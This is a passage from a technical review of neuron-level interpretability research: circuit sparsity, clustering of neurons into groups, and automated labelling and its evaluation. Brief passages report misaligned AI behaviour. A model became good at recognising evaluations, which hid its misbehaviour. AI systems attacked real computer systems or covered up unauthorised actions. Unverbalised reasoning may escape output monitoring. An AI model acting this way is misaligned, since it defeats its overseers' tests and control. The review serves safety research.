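Arora and colleagues tested whether learned features give smaller circuits than neurons, using subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt ends just before a verb, as in "The parents", and is paired with a prompt whose verb has the other number, as in "The parent". The metric is the logit difference between the two verb forms, here "are" and "is". Three harder sets of prompts put words between the subject and the verb or place the verb inside a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like".

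For each set, the researchers scored every unit on 300 training pairs, kept the k highest-scoring units as the circuit and tested them on 40 other pairs. In one test, they set everything outside the circuit to its average activation, and the logit difference should stay close to the intact model's (a score of 1). In the other, they set the circuit itself to its average, and the difference should fall to what remains when they ablate every unit (a score of 0). They did this for neurons, sparse autoencoder features and the raw outputs of attention and MLP blocks.

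Earlier comparisons usually used the outputs of MLP blocks, after the down-projection to the residual stream's size. Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations from before this step, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

The likely reason is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but not on each output coordinate. If a single active neuron carries a signal, a circuit made of neurons, measured before the down-projection, needs only that one unit. The down-projection then spreads the neuron's contribution across thousands of output coordinates, so a circuit made of those coordinates may need many of them to preserve the same signal.

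With this alone, neurons scored slightly worse than autoencoder features when the researchers used integrated gradients. Switching to RelP closed the gap, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores in both directions. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at each token position, so this is less than 0.05% of them.

The comparison somewhat favoured the autoencoders, because the circuit could include their reconstruction error as a single node, however much of the signal it carried. But it didn't include cross-layer transcoders, so it doesn't show that neurons match the units in Anthropic's graphs. Subject–verb agreement is also a simple grammatical behaviour, and other tasks may need many more neurons.

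The result held without matched pairs of prompts. When the researchers scored neurons using only the original prompts, with zero as the comparison value, circuits made of neurons could still be much smaller than those made of the alternatives. This matters because ordinary text rarely comes with a minimally changed counterpart.

The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and calculated a *flow* for each pair:

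flow = (contribution of source to target ÷ activation of target) × score of target

If a source contributes 2 of a target's activation of 8, and the target's score is 4, the flow is 2/8 × 4 = 1. The best results came from counting only direct connections and blocking routes through MLP blocks in between, but reaching 80% faithfulness still took about 100,000 edges. The paper describes this as 10% of the candidates, although its stated maximum of 500,000 candidates per prompt would make it at least 20%. The 100,000 edges average about 100 per neuron, so a short list of neurons doesn't necessarily give a readable diagram.

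For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues traced the 257 neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits, after excluding 12 by hand. They sorted 23 of these neurons into six groups, which matched the supernodes in Anthropic's graph of a different model. They call this match striking, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because they already knew which categories to look for. They also left the other 234 neurons out of the diagram.

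Their test of a single neuron is more convincing. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had an automatically generated description about the word "is" in statements of state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 of their questions about state capitals. On most questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This supports the idea that the model has a separate step from state to capital, with evidence from a dataset rather than one chosen prompt.

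### Does a whole model consist of readable neurons?

Studying a few hundred neurons for one behaviour doesn't show whether most neurons are understandable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study with Cammarata as a co-author, examined this question in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

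On each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced what drove each neuron and how its output affected later neurons, and grouped these small circuits by causal role into *modes*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one dominant mode. For instance, one neuron mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

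Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested whether the descriptions predicted new behaviour. Given only a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

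These tests somewhat reduce the worry that people can invent a unifying explanation for any neuron after the fact. But the results are best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The ablation result also looks less impressive when the shared expert is included. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire did not ablate this expert, an MLP block that runs on every token. If the shared expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. If the program ranks all the active neurons together, the model needs 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

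The group then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit. In ordinary models without experts, the share of neurons fell with size in every family, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3. But the number of neurons per token rose:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
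| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are compatible with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons because the two tests measure very different things. A circuit for verb agreement only has to preserve the difference between two logits, while the loss depends on everything the model needs to predict ordinary text. Arora and colleagues also replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages, whereas Goodfire and its critics used zeros, which tend to disrupt the model more.

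The rising count also doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one function, because a larger model stores more information and may use more of it on each token. But the rise does mean that a complete account of how the model processes even one token would be very long, however clear each neuron's function is.

The router may also account for some of the apparent clarity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't repeated this on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity, so the explanation may not apply there.

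Other researchers were more dismissive of Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure may not directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they combine to produce the model's behaviour. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) was more favourable but noted that nobody outside the leading labs can check whether the results apply to those labs' unpublished architectures.

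### Whether to aim for a full decomposition

While Goodfire was becoming more optimistic about understanding whole networks, two of the largest interpretability teams were moving away from that goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and would work on specific safety problems instead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that ambitious work, including the team's own, had made disappointing progress. It cites superposition, persistent errors in learned dictionaries, and self-repair, which makes causal experiments harder to interpret. It adds that models increasingly act over many steps and use tools, so the process to be explained is far more complicated than a single next-token prediction.

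Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They had expected classifiers built on a few learned features to perform better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. They still consider autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but gave them lower priority because simpler methods usually work better once a researcher knows what to study.

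Their main example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a circuit or a complete account of the model to do this. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

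This is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful, but it doesn't show that full understanding is impossible, and Nanda and colleagues don't claim that it is. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that requiring research to be useful within ten years would have ruled out the work of Newton and Darwin, who couldn't have predicted its uses. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

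Anthropic's team had pursued full decomposition for longer. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring their outputs may no longer catch problems. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate incidents, including cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Both reasons are about urgency and would apply even if full decomposition were possible.

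Goodfire's findings address only some of the reasons for these changes. If neurons are already good units, researchers don't need to train dictionaries or accept their errors. Self-repair would still be a problem, because a backup made of perfectly clear neurons can still hide the effect of the part it replaces. It would also still be difficult to explain an agent that acts over thousands of steps. Cammarata expects AI agents to run experiments on neurons at a scale people could not, which would help with the workload. Arora and colleagues also favour neurons, but they say that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need a principled way to cluster them.

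## How neurons are grouped by function

Automatically grouping a circuit's units into supernodes usually requires a numerical measure of how similar two units' functions are, and several such measures exist.

### Four kinds of similarity

Researchers have treated two units as similar on four different grounds:

1. *They fire together.* Their activations are high on the same inputs.
2. *Their top examples look alike.* The texts or images that activate them most strongly have something in common.
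3. *Their weights connect alike.* They read from similar earlier units and write to similar later ones.
4. *They have the same causes and effects.* On a given prompt, the same input tokens drive them and they push the same outputs.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose two neurons activate only on "Dallas", but one raises the logit of "Austin" by 1 and the other lowers it by 0.8. Their activations are perfectly correlated, their top examples are the same, and their input weights may be identical. But if a program groups them together, switching the group off lowers the logit by only 0.2, and a researcher might conclude that neither neuron matters. Arora and colleagues, who built the ADAG pipeline, report that neurons with similar inputs often have opposing effects on the output.

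Top-activating examples can also be a poor guide to what a single unit does. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned feature in Gemma-2-2B that activates on words like "on" and on certain verbs. It mainly makes the model produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on", which would be hard to guess from the words that activate it.

Researchers can read weights without running any prompts, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that strong connections between features did not always hold when the model processed text. They therefore used the weights only to propose tokens that might activate a feature, then ran the model and kept the tokens that did. This gave usable descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, but only 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the rest probably depend on context, which can't be read from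 the weights alone.

The fourth ground is the closest to what a causal explanation needs, and it is the one ADAG uses.

### Attribution profiles

For each neuron and each prompt, ADAG computes an attribution profile, which consists of two vectors. The first gives the neuron's input attribution from each token i, and the second gives its output contribution to each logit j:

input attribution(i) = x(i) · ∂m/∂x(i)

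output contribution(j) = m · ∂y(j)/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation, x(i) is the embedding of token i, and y(j) is one of the model's five highest logits. The gradients come from RelP, which freezes gates and attention weights. On the Dallas question, for example, 0.8 of a neuron's activation might come from "Dallas" and 0.2 from "state", and the neuron might add 1.5 to the logit of "Austin" and 0.3 to that of "Texas".

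People who grouped features by hand mostly relied on top examples and on the tokens whose logits a feature raises directly. Both describe a feature only at the position where it fires. To see how much this leaves out, Arora and colleagues traced what drove 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in the passages that activated them most. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Effects can also be distant, since more than half the time the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position.

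ADAG's profiles leave out the special token that marks the beginning of a text, although this token receives most of the input attribution in later layers. Arora and colleagues suspect that this high attribution is a side effect of how attention works, in which case leaving the token out is sensible. Even so, the input half of a late neuron's profile covers less than half of the input attribution.

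### From profiles to groups

ADAG turns the profiles into groups in six steps:

1. *Compare each pair of neurons on each prompt.* The program computes the cosine similarity of their input vectors, and separately of their output vectors. The cosine of u and v is u · v divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.
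2. *Combine the two similarities.* The program sets negative values to 0 and takes the harmonic mean, 2ac/(a + c), where a is the input similarity and c is the output similarity.
3. *Average over prompts.* Only prompts where both neurons are part of the circuit count. If there are none, the pair's similarity is 0.
4. *Build a normalised Laplacian.* The similarities form a matrix A, and D is a diagonal matrix that holds each neuron's total similarity to all neurons. The Laplacian is L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix.
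5. *Give each neuron coordinates.* The program finds the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each neuron has one entry in each eigenvector, and these k entries become its position.
6. *Run k-means.* This standard algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. The table compares it with two simpler rules for one prompt. One way to avoid negative similarities is to use the rescaled mean, (S + 1)/2, where S is the plain mean.

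| Input similarity | Output similarity | Plain mean | Rescaled mean | Harmonic mean after clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0 |

The first pair has nearly the same causes but almost unrelated effects, and a plain mean would still give the neurons a moderate similarity. The second pair, which resembles the two "Dallas" neurons above, has a similarity above 0.5 after rescaling.

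Suppose four neurons form two pairs, with similarity 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs. Each neuron's total similarity is 2, including its similarity to itself, and the eigenvalues of the Laplacian L are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0 can be chosen so that one is constant on the first pair and zero on the second, and the other is the reverse. Up to scale, the neurons' coordinates are then (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), and k-means with k = 2 recovers the pairs. Dividing by the totals stops neurons that are similar to many others from dominating the result, which helps keep the groups balanced.

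The averaging in step 3 can hide opposed effects. If two neurons score 0.9 on one prompt and 0 on another because their effects are opposed there, their similarity is still 0.45. Also, a pair that appears together on just one prompt gets its whole score from that prompt. A high score based on one prompt could easily be a coincidence, because the output vectors have only five entries per prompt, and two random directions in five dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.45 in absolute value.

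### How well separated the groups are

Arora and colleagues compared several versions of this procedure on their state-capital questions, with 16 and 64 groups. They measured three things:

- *Opposing pairs* are the share of pairs within a group whose contributions have opposite signs on every logit.
- *Silhouette* compares a neuron's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), averaged over neurons, and its maximum is 1.
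- *Size variation* is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean.

Each cell in the table gives the result for 16 groups and then for 64.

| Method | Opposing pairs | Silhouette | Size variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised Laplacian (ADAG) | 0.1%, 0.0% | 0.07, 0.19 | 0.34, 0.39 |
| Clamped plain mean, normalised Laplacian | 1.3%, 0.5% | −0.10, 0.14 | 0.25, 0.40 |
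| Harmonic mean, unnormalised Laplacian | 1.3%, 11.7% | 0.09, 0.20 | 1.91, 3.05 |
| Clamped plain mean, unnormalised Laplacian | 0.5%, 5.2% | 0.09, 0.27 | 1.79, 2.04 |
| K-means on the joined profiles | 14.4%, 10.3% | −0.06, 0.02 | 2.97, 4.16 |

Most of the fall in opposing pairs from 14.4% to 0.1% doesn't depend on the harmonic mean, since the clamped plain mean already lowers the share to 1.3%. The method also partly guarantees the result, because ADAG gives such a pair a similarity of 0 before clustering starts. The measure is lenient too, since two neurons that oppose each other on four of the five logits don't count as an opposing pair.

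The silhouette scores are low, which means a typical neuron is only slightly closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. If its average distance to the other group is 1, its average distance to its own group is 0.81 for a score of 0.19 and 0.93 for a score of 0.07. The scores are this low even though they use the same profiles as the clustering. The best score in the comparison was only 0.27, and the method that achieved it produced very uneven groups and more opposing pairs.

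The neurons' roles probably overlap or differ only gradually, so the algorithm has to draw boundaries where there are no clear gaps. Such groups can still be useful, just as it is useful to divide the continuous colour spectrum into red, orange and yellow. But the exact boundaries deserve little weight, and a neuron near one of them might change groups after a small change to the prompts or settings.

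Researchers also choose the number of groups by hand, and nothing in the method determines which number is right. Arora and colleagues used 64 for the state capitals, 20 for a set of prompts that elicit harmful medical advice, and 256 for two-digit addition. With 50 states, 64 groups leave room for at least one per state, while 16 groups have to combine states.

### Letting a language model sort descriptions

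Patel and colleagues group units with a language model, GPT-5 mini, instead of the numerical measure. For each unit in an attribution graph, the model writes a description based on five texts that activate the unit and the tokens that the unit promotes or suppresses. It then groups the descriptions in three passes. It proposes groups for the 50 most influential units, assigns the others in batches of 50, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. It can leave units ungrouped. Patel and colleagues instruct the model to separate units that represent a concept from units that make the network output it, which addresses part of the problem of opposite or different effects.

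This method groups units mainly on the second ground, that their top examples are similar. It does not use each unit's layer or position, or how the units influence one another.

Grouping features with a language model works well on two-step questions about capitals. In Gemma-2-2B, with transcoder features as the units, it produced a group for the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 prompts. In two of the three failures, the graph contained the relevant features but the language model didn't group them. In the third, the graph had no relevant features. These results call for some caution because the language model also sees the prompt and the network's top three predictions. Any capable model can infer from these that Texas connects Dallas with Austin, and therefore which group to look for. But it can't easily invent the group, because it has to fill it with features whose descriptions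 fit.

Patel and colleagues repeated the grouping with raw MLP neurons on the same 100 prompts. The language model grouped 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. Some expected groups were missing from the neuron graphs, such as Vermont in a question about Burlington, and Philadelphia and New Jersey in one about Wilmington, Delaware. Patel and colleagues take the low percentage as a sign that many neurons don't represent a clean concept.

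The percentages exaggerate the gap. The neuron graphs had 148 units on average and the transcoder graphs 45, so the language model grouped about 32 neurons and 27 features per graph. Patel and colleagues chose the larger neuron graphs to make these counts comparable. Larger graphs also include less influential units, which may be less relevant to the question. The missing groups are better evidence of a real difference, but they may reflect the method as much as the neurons, because each description covers everything a neuron responds to, not just its role on the prompt.

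The method did much worse on arithmetic. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the result. The language model produced 1,885 groups from about 200 addition prompts, but a second model judged that only 12 of the groups' descriptions named any arithmetic mechanism. Most named a symbol in the prompt, such as a particular digit or the plus sign. The groups were still coherent, since a language model given a group's description picked out the one member among ten features 87% of the time. Units can therefore have a lot in common without the grouping showing anything about how the network gets its answer.

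ADAG's groups for addition were more informative. One tends to be active when the sum is near 40 or 140, and another when the sum is even. ADAG used a different model and neurons instead of transcoder features, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the difference is to be expected, because a neuron that helps to compute "42" may activate on all kinds of numbers in ordinary text, and a description based on that text would miss what it does in a sum.

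### Grouping by response to related prompts

Another way to find out what a unit does in context is to vary the context. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, start from a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model writes four or five related sentences, called probes, that mention the same concepts in a similar form. For each feature, a program records which token activates it most in each probe. Fixed rules then assign it one of four roles:

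- *Dictionary features* respond to the same meaningful word every time.
- *Concept features* respond to a small family of related words.
- *Relationship features* respond diffusely across the sentence.
- *Say-X features* respond to words such as "is" or "the" that come shortly before or after a meaningful word X, and lie in the later layers.

Features with the same role and the same name form a group. Judged by the original prompt alone, one feature seemed to detect "is". But across the probes it also responded to "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so its name under the rules is "Say (capital)".

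Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can check why any feature is in its group, but the naming can still be too coarse. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change the model's output from Vermont's capital to Kansas's, it produced "Hutchinson", another city in Kansas, instead of Topeka. The features grouped under Kansas seemed to represent the state's cities in general.

That attempt was one of many in a large test in which Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model's answer changed to the second state's capital. They could compare their groups with human ones only for Dallas, where the pipeline had placed 458 features in eight groups and people had placed 21 in five. With Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the human groups 38 times. Random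 features never succeeded, and the most influential features, chosen without regard to groups, succeeded at most six times. The automatic groups did about as well as the human ones on this test, though they contained many more features.

Across all 2,450 pairs of states, the swaps succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for influential ones. A pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups worked, either at the default strength or, if that failed, at a better one found by search. Swapping all three groups at the default strength succeeded 31.4% of the time. The random features also had several attempts and a search over strengths, so the extra attempts can't explain the large gap between 0.7% and 72.8%. The success rate was 77.8% for books and their authors, 41.7% for products and company founders, and 18.9%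 for painters' first names.

These swaps show that the groups contain features related to the right concept, but they are less informative about the boundaries between groups. If the Texas group mixed two different mechanisms that both promote "Austin", amplifying them together might work just as well.

### Groups in image classifiers, and groups based on one number

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) groups units in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. Each unit is a feature map, which applies one detector across the whole image. The program cuts images into patches and finds the 50 that activate each unit most. To build a circuit for a class such as "bee", it works backwards from that class's output. For each unit it has already selected, it keeps up to 16 influential units from the previous layer.

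The grouping then has two stages. First, the program clusters each unit's patches, so a unit that responds to both cat faces and cars would get one cluster for each. It compares patches by the average activations they produce in a layer rather than by their pixels, and uses the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters. Second, it groups similar clusters from different units, so two units share a group if any of their patch clusters match.

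A unit can therefore belong to several groups, whereas ADAG assigns each neuron to exactly one. Allowing several groups is a clear advantage for units with mixed functions. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, placing it in a single group either misrepresents one of its roles or creates a group with no simple description.

The main tests in *NeurFlow* support the choice of units more than the grouping. Masking the selected units at one GoogLeNet layer cut accuracy to nearly zero, while masking the same number of random units had little effect. An experiment on images that ResNet50 had misclassified as bees is more relevant to the grouping. In one late layer, Cao and colleagues found separate groups for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Masking the units in the petal and background groups changed the predictions from "bee" to other classes, while masking random units barely changed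 them. The images most affected by masking each group also contained that group's feature. This is good evidence that the groups had different effects, though it covers only one class in detail.

*NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) uses a much cruder measure and gets much worse groups. It averages GPT-2 Large's internal representations of 2,000 sentences to get a single vector for a concept, such as male stereotypes. It then feeds this vector to the model, records one activation per neuron, and runs k-means on those numbers. With only one number per neuron, k-means divides a line into intervals, so two neurons that both have an activation of 0.5 will be in the same group even if one promotes "he" and the other "she".

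Kavuri and colleagues tested whether the model predicted more masculine or more feminine words after a short biography. In every setting they tried, removing a cluster of neurons made the predictions less accurate for both men and women. In the most damaging case, accuracy fell from 98% to 17% for men and from 95% to 10% for women. In contrast, removing 11 neurons that they had ranked individually cut accuracy to 5% for men and raised it to 99% for women. That ranking subtracted each neuron's effect on feminine words from its effect on masculine ones, so it used information that the clustering lacked. These results are much as one would expect, because neurons that fire alike on a concept don't necessarily have the same effect, and a clustering that ignores effects will group neurons with different effects together.

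### One unit on different occasions

All of these methods sort units, but the same unit can also fire for different reasons at different times. Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore cluster the occasions on which a single transcoder feature fires:

1. They sample 100 texts that activate the feature, with extra weight on rare strong activations.
2. For each text, they list what contributed most to the activation. The list includes earlier features, as well as attention heads together with how far back they looked.
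3. They discard contributors that appear in only a small share of the texts.
4. They compare every two lists by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in the two lists. If p, q and r contributed on one occasion and q, r and s on another, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5.
5. An algorithm called DBSCAN joins occasions that lie close together and sets isolated ones aside. It doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance, though someone still has to decide how close is close enough.

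In Gemma-2-2B, features in the first layer had 1.05 clusters on average, so nearly all of them fired for one kind of reason. The average was 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. The averages in these later layers are surprisingly high, because dictionary features are supposed to have a single meaning.

A feature probably has fewer functions than clusters, because different causes can serve the same function. One feature in layer 12 had several clusters that seemed unrelated. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues isolated the words that contributed through attention, they saw that the feature responded to things the text had already mentioned or had marked with words such as "the", "this" or "former". They acknowledge that other settings might merge some of the clusters. The cluster counts also aren't directly comparable with Tigges and colleagues' finding that most neurons had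 a single mode, because the two studies used different models, units and definitions of a cluster.

A unit's profile, averaged over many prompts, may not match its behavior on any one of them. This is less of a problem for ADAG's state-capital questions, which all have the same form, than it would be for varied text.

### Does one cluster mean one mechanism?

The clusters depend on several choices unrelated to the model, so a cluster may not correspond to one step in the model's reasoning.

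The choice of prompts affects how well the neurons can be separated. In the question about Dallas, the word "Texas" never appears. Neurons that represent Dallas and neurons that represent Texas are both activated mostly by the token "Dallas", and both push the output towards "Austin", so their profiles may be almost the same. The manual grouping kept Dallas and Texas apart, but one of ADAG's groups is labelled "Dallas Texas". If it contains both kinds of neuron, it has merged the two steps that make this example interesting. Adding prompts that mention Texas directly would help to separate them, because only the Texas neurons should respond strongly to that word.

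Statistical criteria don't settle how many groups to use. Birardi and Paulo ran several clustering methods on the measurements behind their four roles, using about 8,000 features. One method found 13 clusters, another levelled off at 8, and a third selected 10. When they set k-means to four, the clusters had an adjusted Rand index of about 0.51 with the four roles, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For the state-capital data alone, the index was 0.35. However, moving any one of the thresholds that define the roles by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. So a set of rules can give consistent results even when other reasonable methods would group the same features differently.

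The attribution method also affects which neurons are grouped together. Ordinary gradients give a saturated neuron an output contribution of 0, so it can't resemble any other neuron. RelP may give the same neuron a large contribution, which lets it join a group. But because RelP freezes attention weights, two neurons with identical profiles might direct attention to different words. Arora and colleagues suggest adding profiles to capture such effects. Backup components are harder to capture because the program discards inactive ones before the grouping starts.

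Even perfect profiles would leave out how neurons in a group depend on one another. Consider two small networks with an input s = 1 and two neurons, p and q:

- *In sequence:* p = s, q = p, and y = q
- *In parallel:* p = s, q = s, and y = (p + q)/2

In both networks, p and q get all their activation from s, and both raise y. Every cosine similarity is 1, so ADAG would put p and q in the same group in either case. But p feeds into q in the first network, while the two are independent copies in the second. If p is set to 0, q and y both fall to 0 in the first network, while in the second q stays at 1 and y falls only to ½.

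## Labels for neuron groups, and tests of those labels

A clustering program only outputs lists of neurons. To turn these into an explanation, automated pipelines use a language model to describe each group. These labels can be plausible but wrong, so the pipelines also score them. Steering the neurons is a stricter test, which some labels fail.

### Scoring a description by what it predicts

The method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who applied it to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a page of course notes, sets out the steps:

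1. *Explain.* A language model reads texts in which each token is paired with the neuron's activation, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. *Simulate.* Another model reads the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. *Score.* The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

According to OpenAI's summary of the work, over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did.

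ADAG applies the same idea to groups of neurons, after averaging the attribution profiles of each group's neurons on each prompt. A fine-tuned Llama model describes the group's causes from prompts in which the most influential tokens are marked. Claude Haiku 4.5 describes the group's effects from possible next tokens, each with a score from −10 to 10 for how strongly the group promotes or suppresses it. ADAG generates several descriptions of each kind, and a simulator predicts the scores from each description. ADAG keeps the description of each kind whose predictions correlate best with the actual scores. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the two selected descriptions into a label of one to three words, such as "Dallas Texas", or "not[southern capitals]" for a group that suppresses southern capitals.

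Arora and colleagues compared the model's descriptions of eight hand-made neuron groups from the Dallas question with an expert's descriptions. The same simulators scored both sets.

| Hand-made group | Inputs: human | Inputs: model | Outputs: human | Outputs: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
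| Location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

On average, the model scored about the same as the expert on inputs (0.774 against 0.779) and much higher on outputs (0.812 against 0.648). The model had an advantage because only the best of its 20 attempts at each description counted. Haiku also wrote the output descriptions and predicted scores from them, so their wording may have suited it as a simulator.

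An inaccurate description can also score well on correlation, because correlation ignores any constant added to all the predictions. Suppose a group's true effects on three tokens are 2, 0 and −6, and the simulator predicts 10, 8 and 2. The correlation is 1, even though the description implies that the group promotes the third token when the group actually suppresses it.

The scores also apply to the full descriptions, not to the short labels in the diagrams. Arora and colleagues give two lists of labels for the same 64 groups, and the lists sometimes differ. Group 51 is "not[Warwick geography]" in one and "not[factual answers]" in the other.

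Patel and colleagues ran their feature test on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. In this test, a language model must pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to a given group. It was right 81–83% of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, 67% for the human groups, and 22% for random groups. In a similar test with texts instead of features, the automatic and human groups both scored about 82%, and random groups scored 55%. The scores in both tests depend on the grouping as well as the description, since a group whose members resemble one another is easier to describe.

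### Three claims in one label

A label like "Texas" can mean at least three things:

- *Activation:* the group is active when the text involves Texas.
- *Effect:* changing the group's activity changes how likely the model is to produce answers related to Texas.
- *Role:* the group represents the state in the model's reasoning, and later parts use it to find the capital.

The original method tests only the claim about activation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The description "full stops" would score equally well in either case.

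ADAG's output descriptions are about effects, but they are tested on how well they predict gradient-based estimates of those effects, computed with the attention weights frozen. A high score means that a description matches these estimates, which may differ from the effects of changing the neurons. Showing that a group plays a particular role requires more specific evidence still. Lindsey and colleagues provided such evidence when they replaced the Texas features with California ones and got "Sacramento", which showed that later parts of the model could use the state they supplied.

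Even claims about activation can be wrong if they rest on a narrow set of examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, could seem to encode one simple concept while encoding something far more complex. They looked at the sentences that activated a neuron most in several datasets. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports that each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. A researcher with only one dataset would have seen one pattern and had little reason to doubt it. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the small share of possible sentences that any text collection covers.

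Strong activations also don't show which earlier words caused them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that highlighting the active tokens often produced descriptions as vague as "variety of words on variety of topics". They therefore show only the words that activated the unit or contributed to it through attention. ADAG's input attributions serve a similar purpose, but its labels describe the groups' behaviour only on the prompts it traced, so the "Dallas Texas" neurons may do other things in other texts.

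### High scores without causal effects

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons that had scored at least 0.8. For each description, they collected sentences containing something it covered and sentences containing something the neuron responded to. The neurons were active on only 64% of the things their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the things that activated the neurons. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

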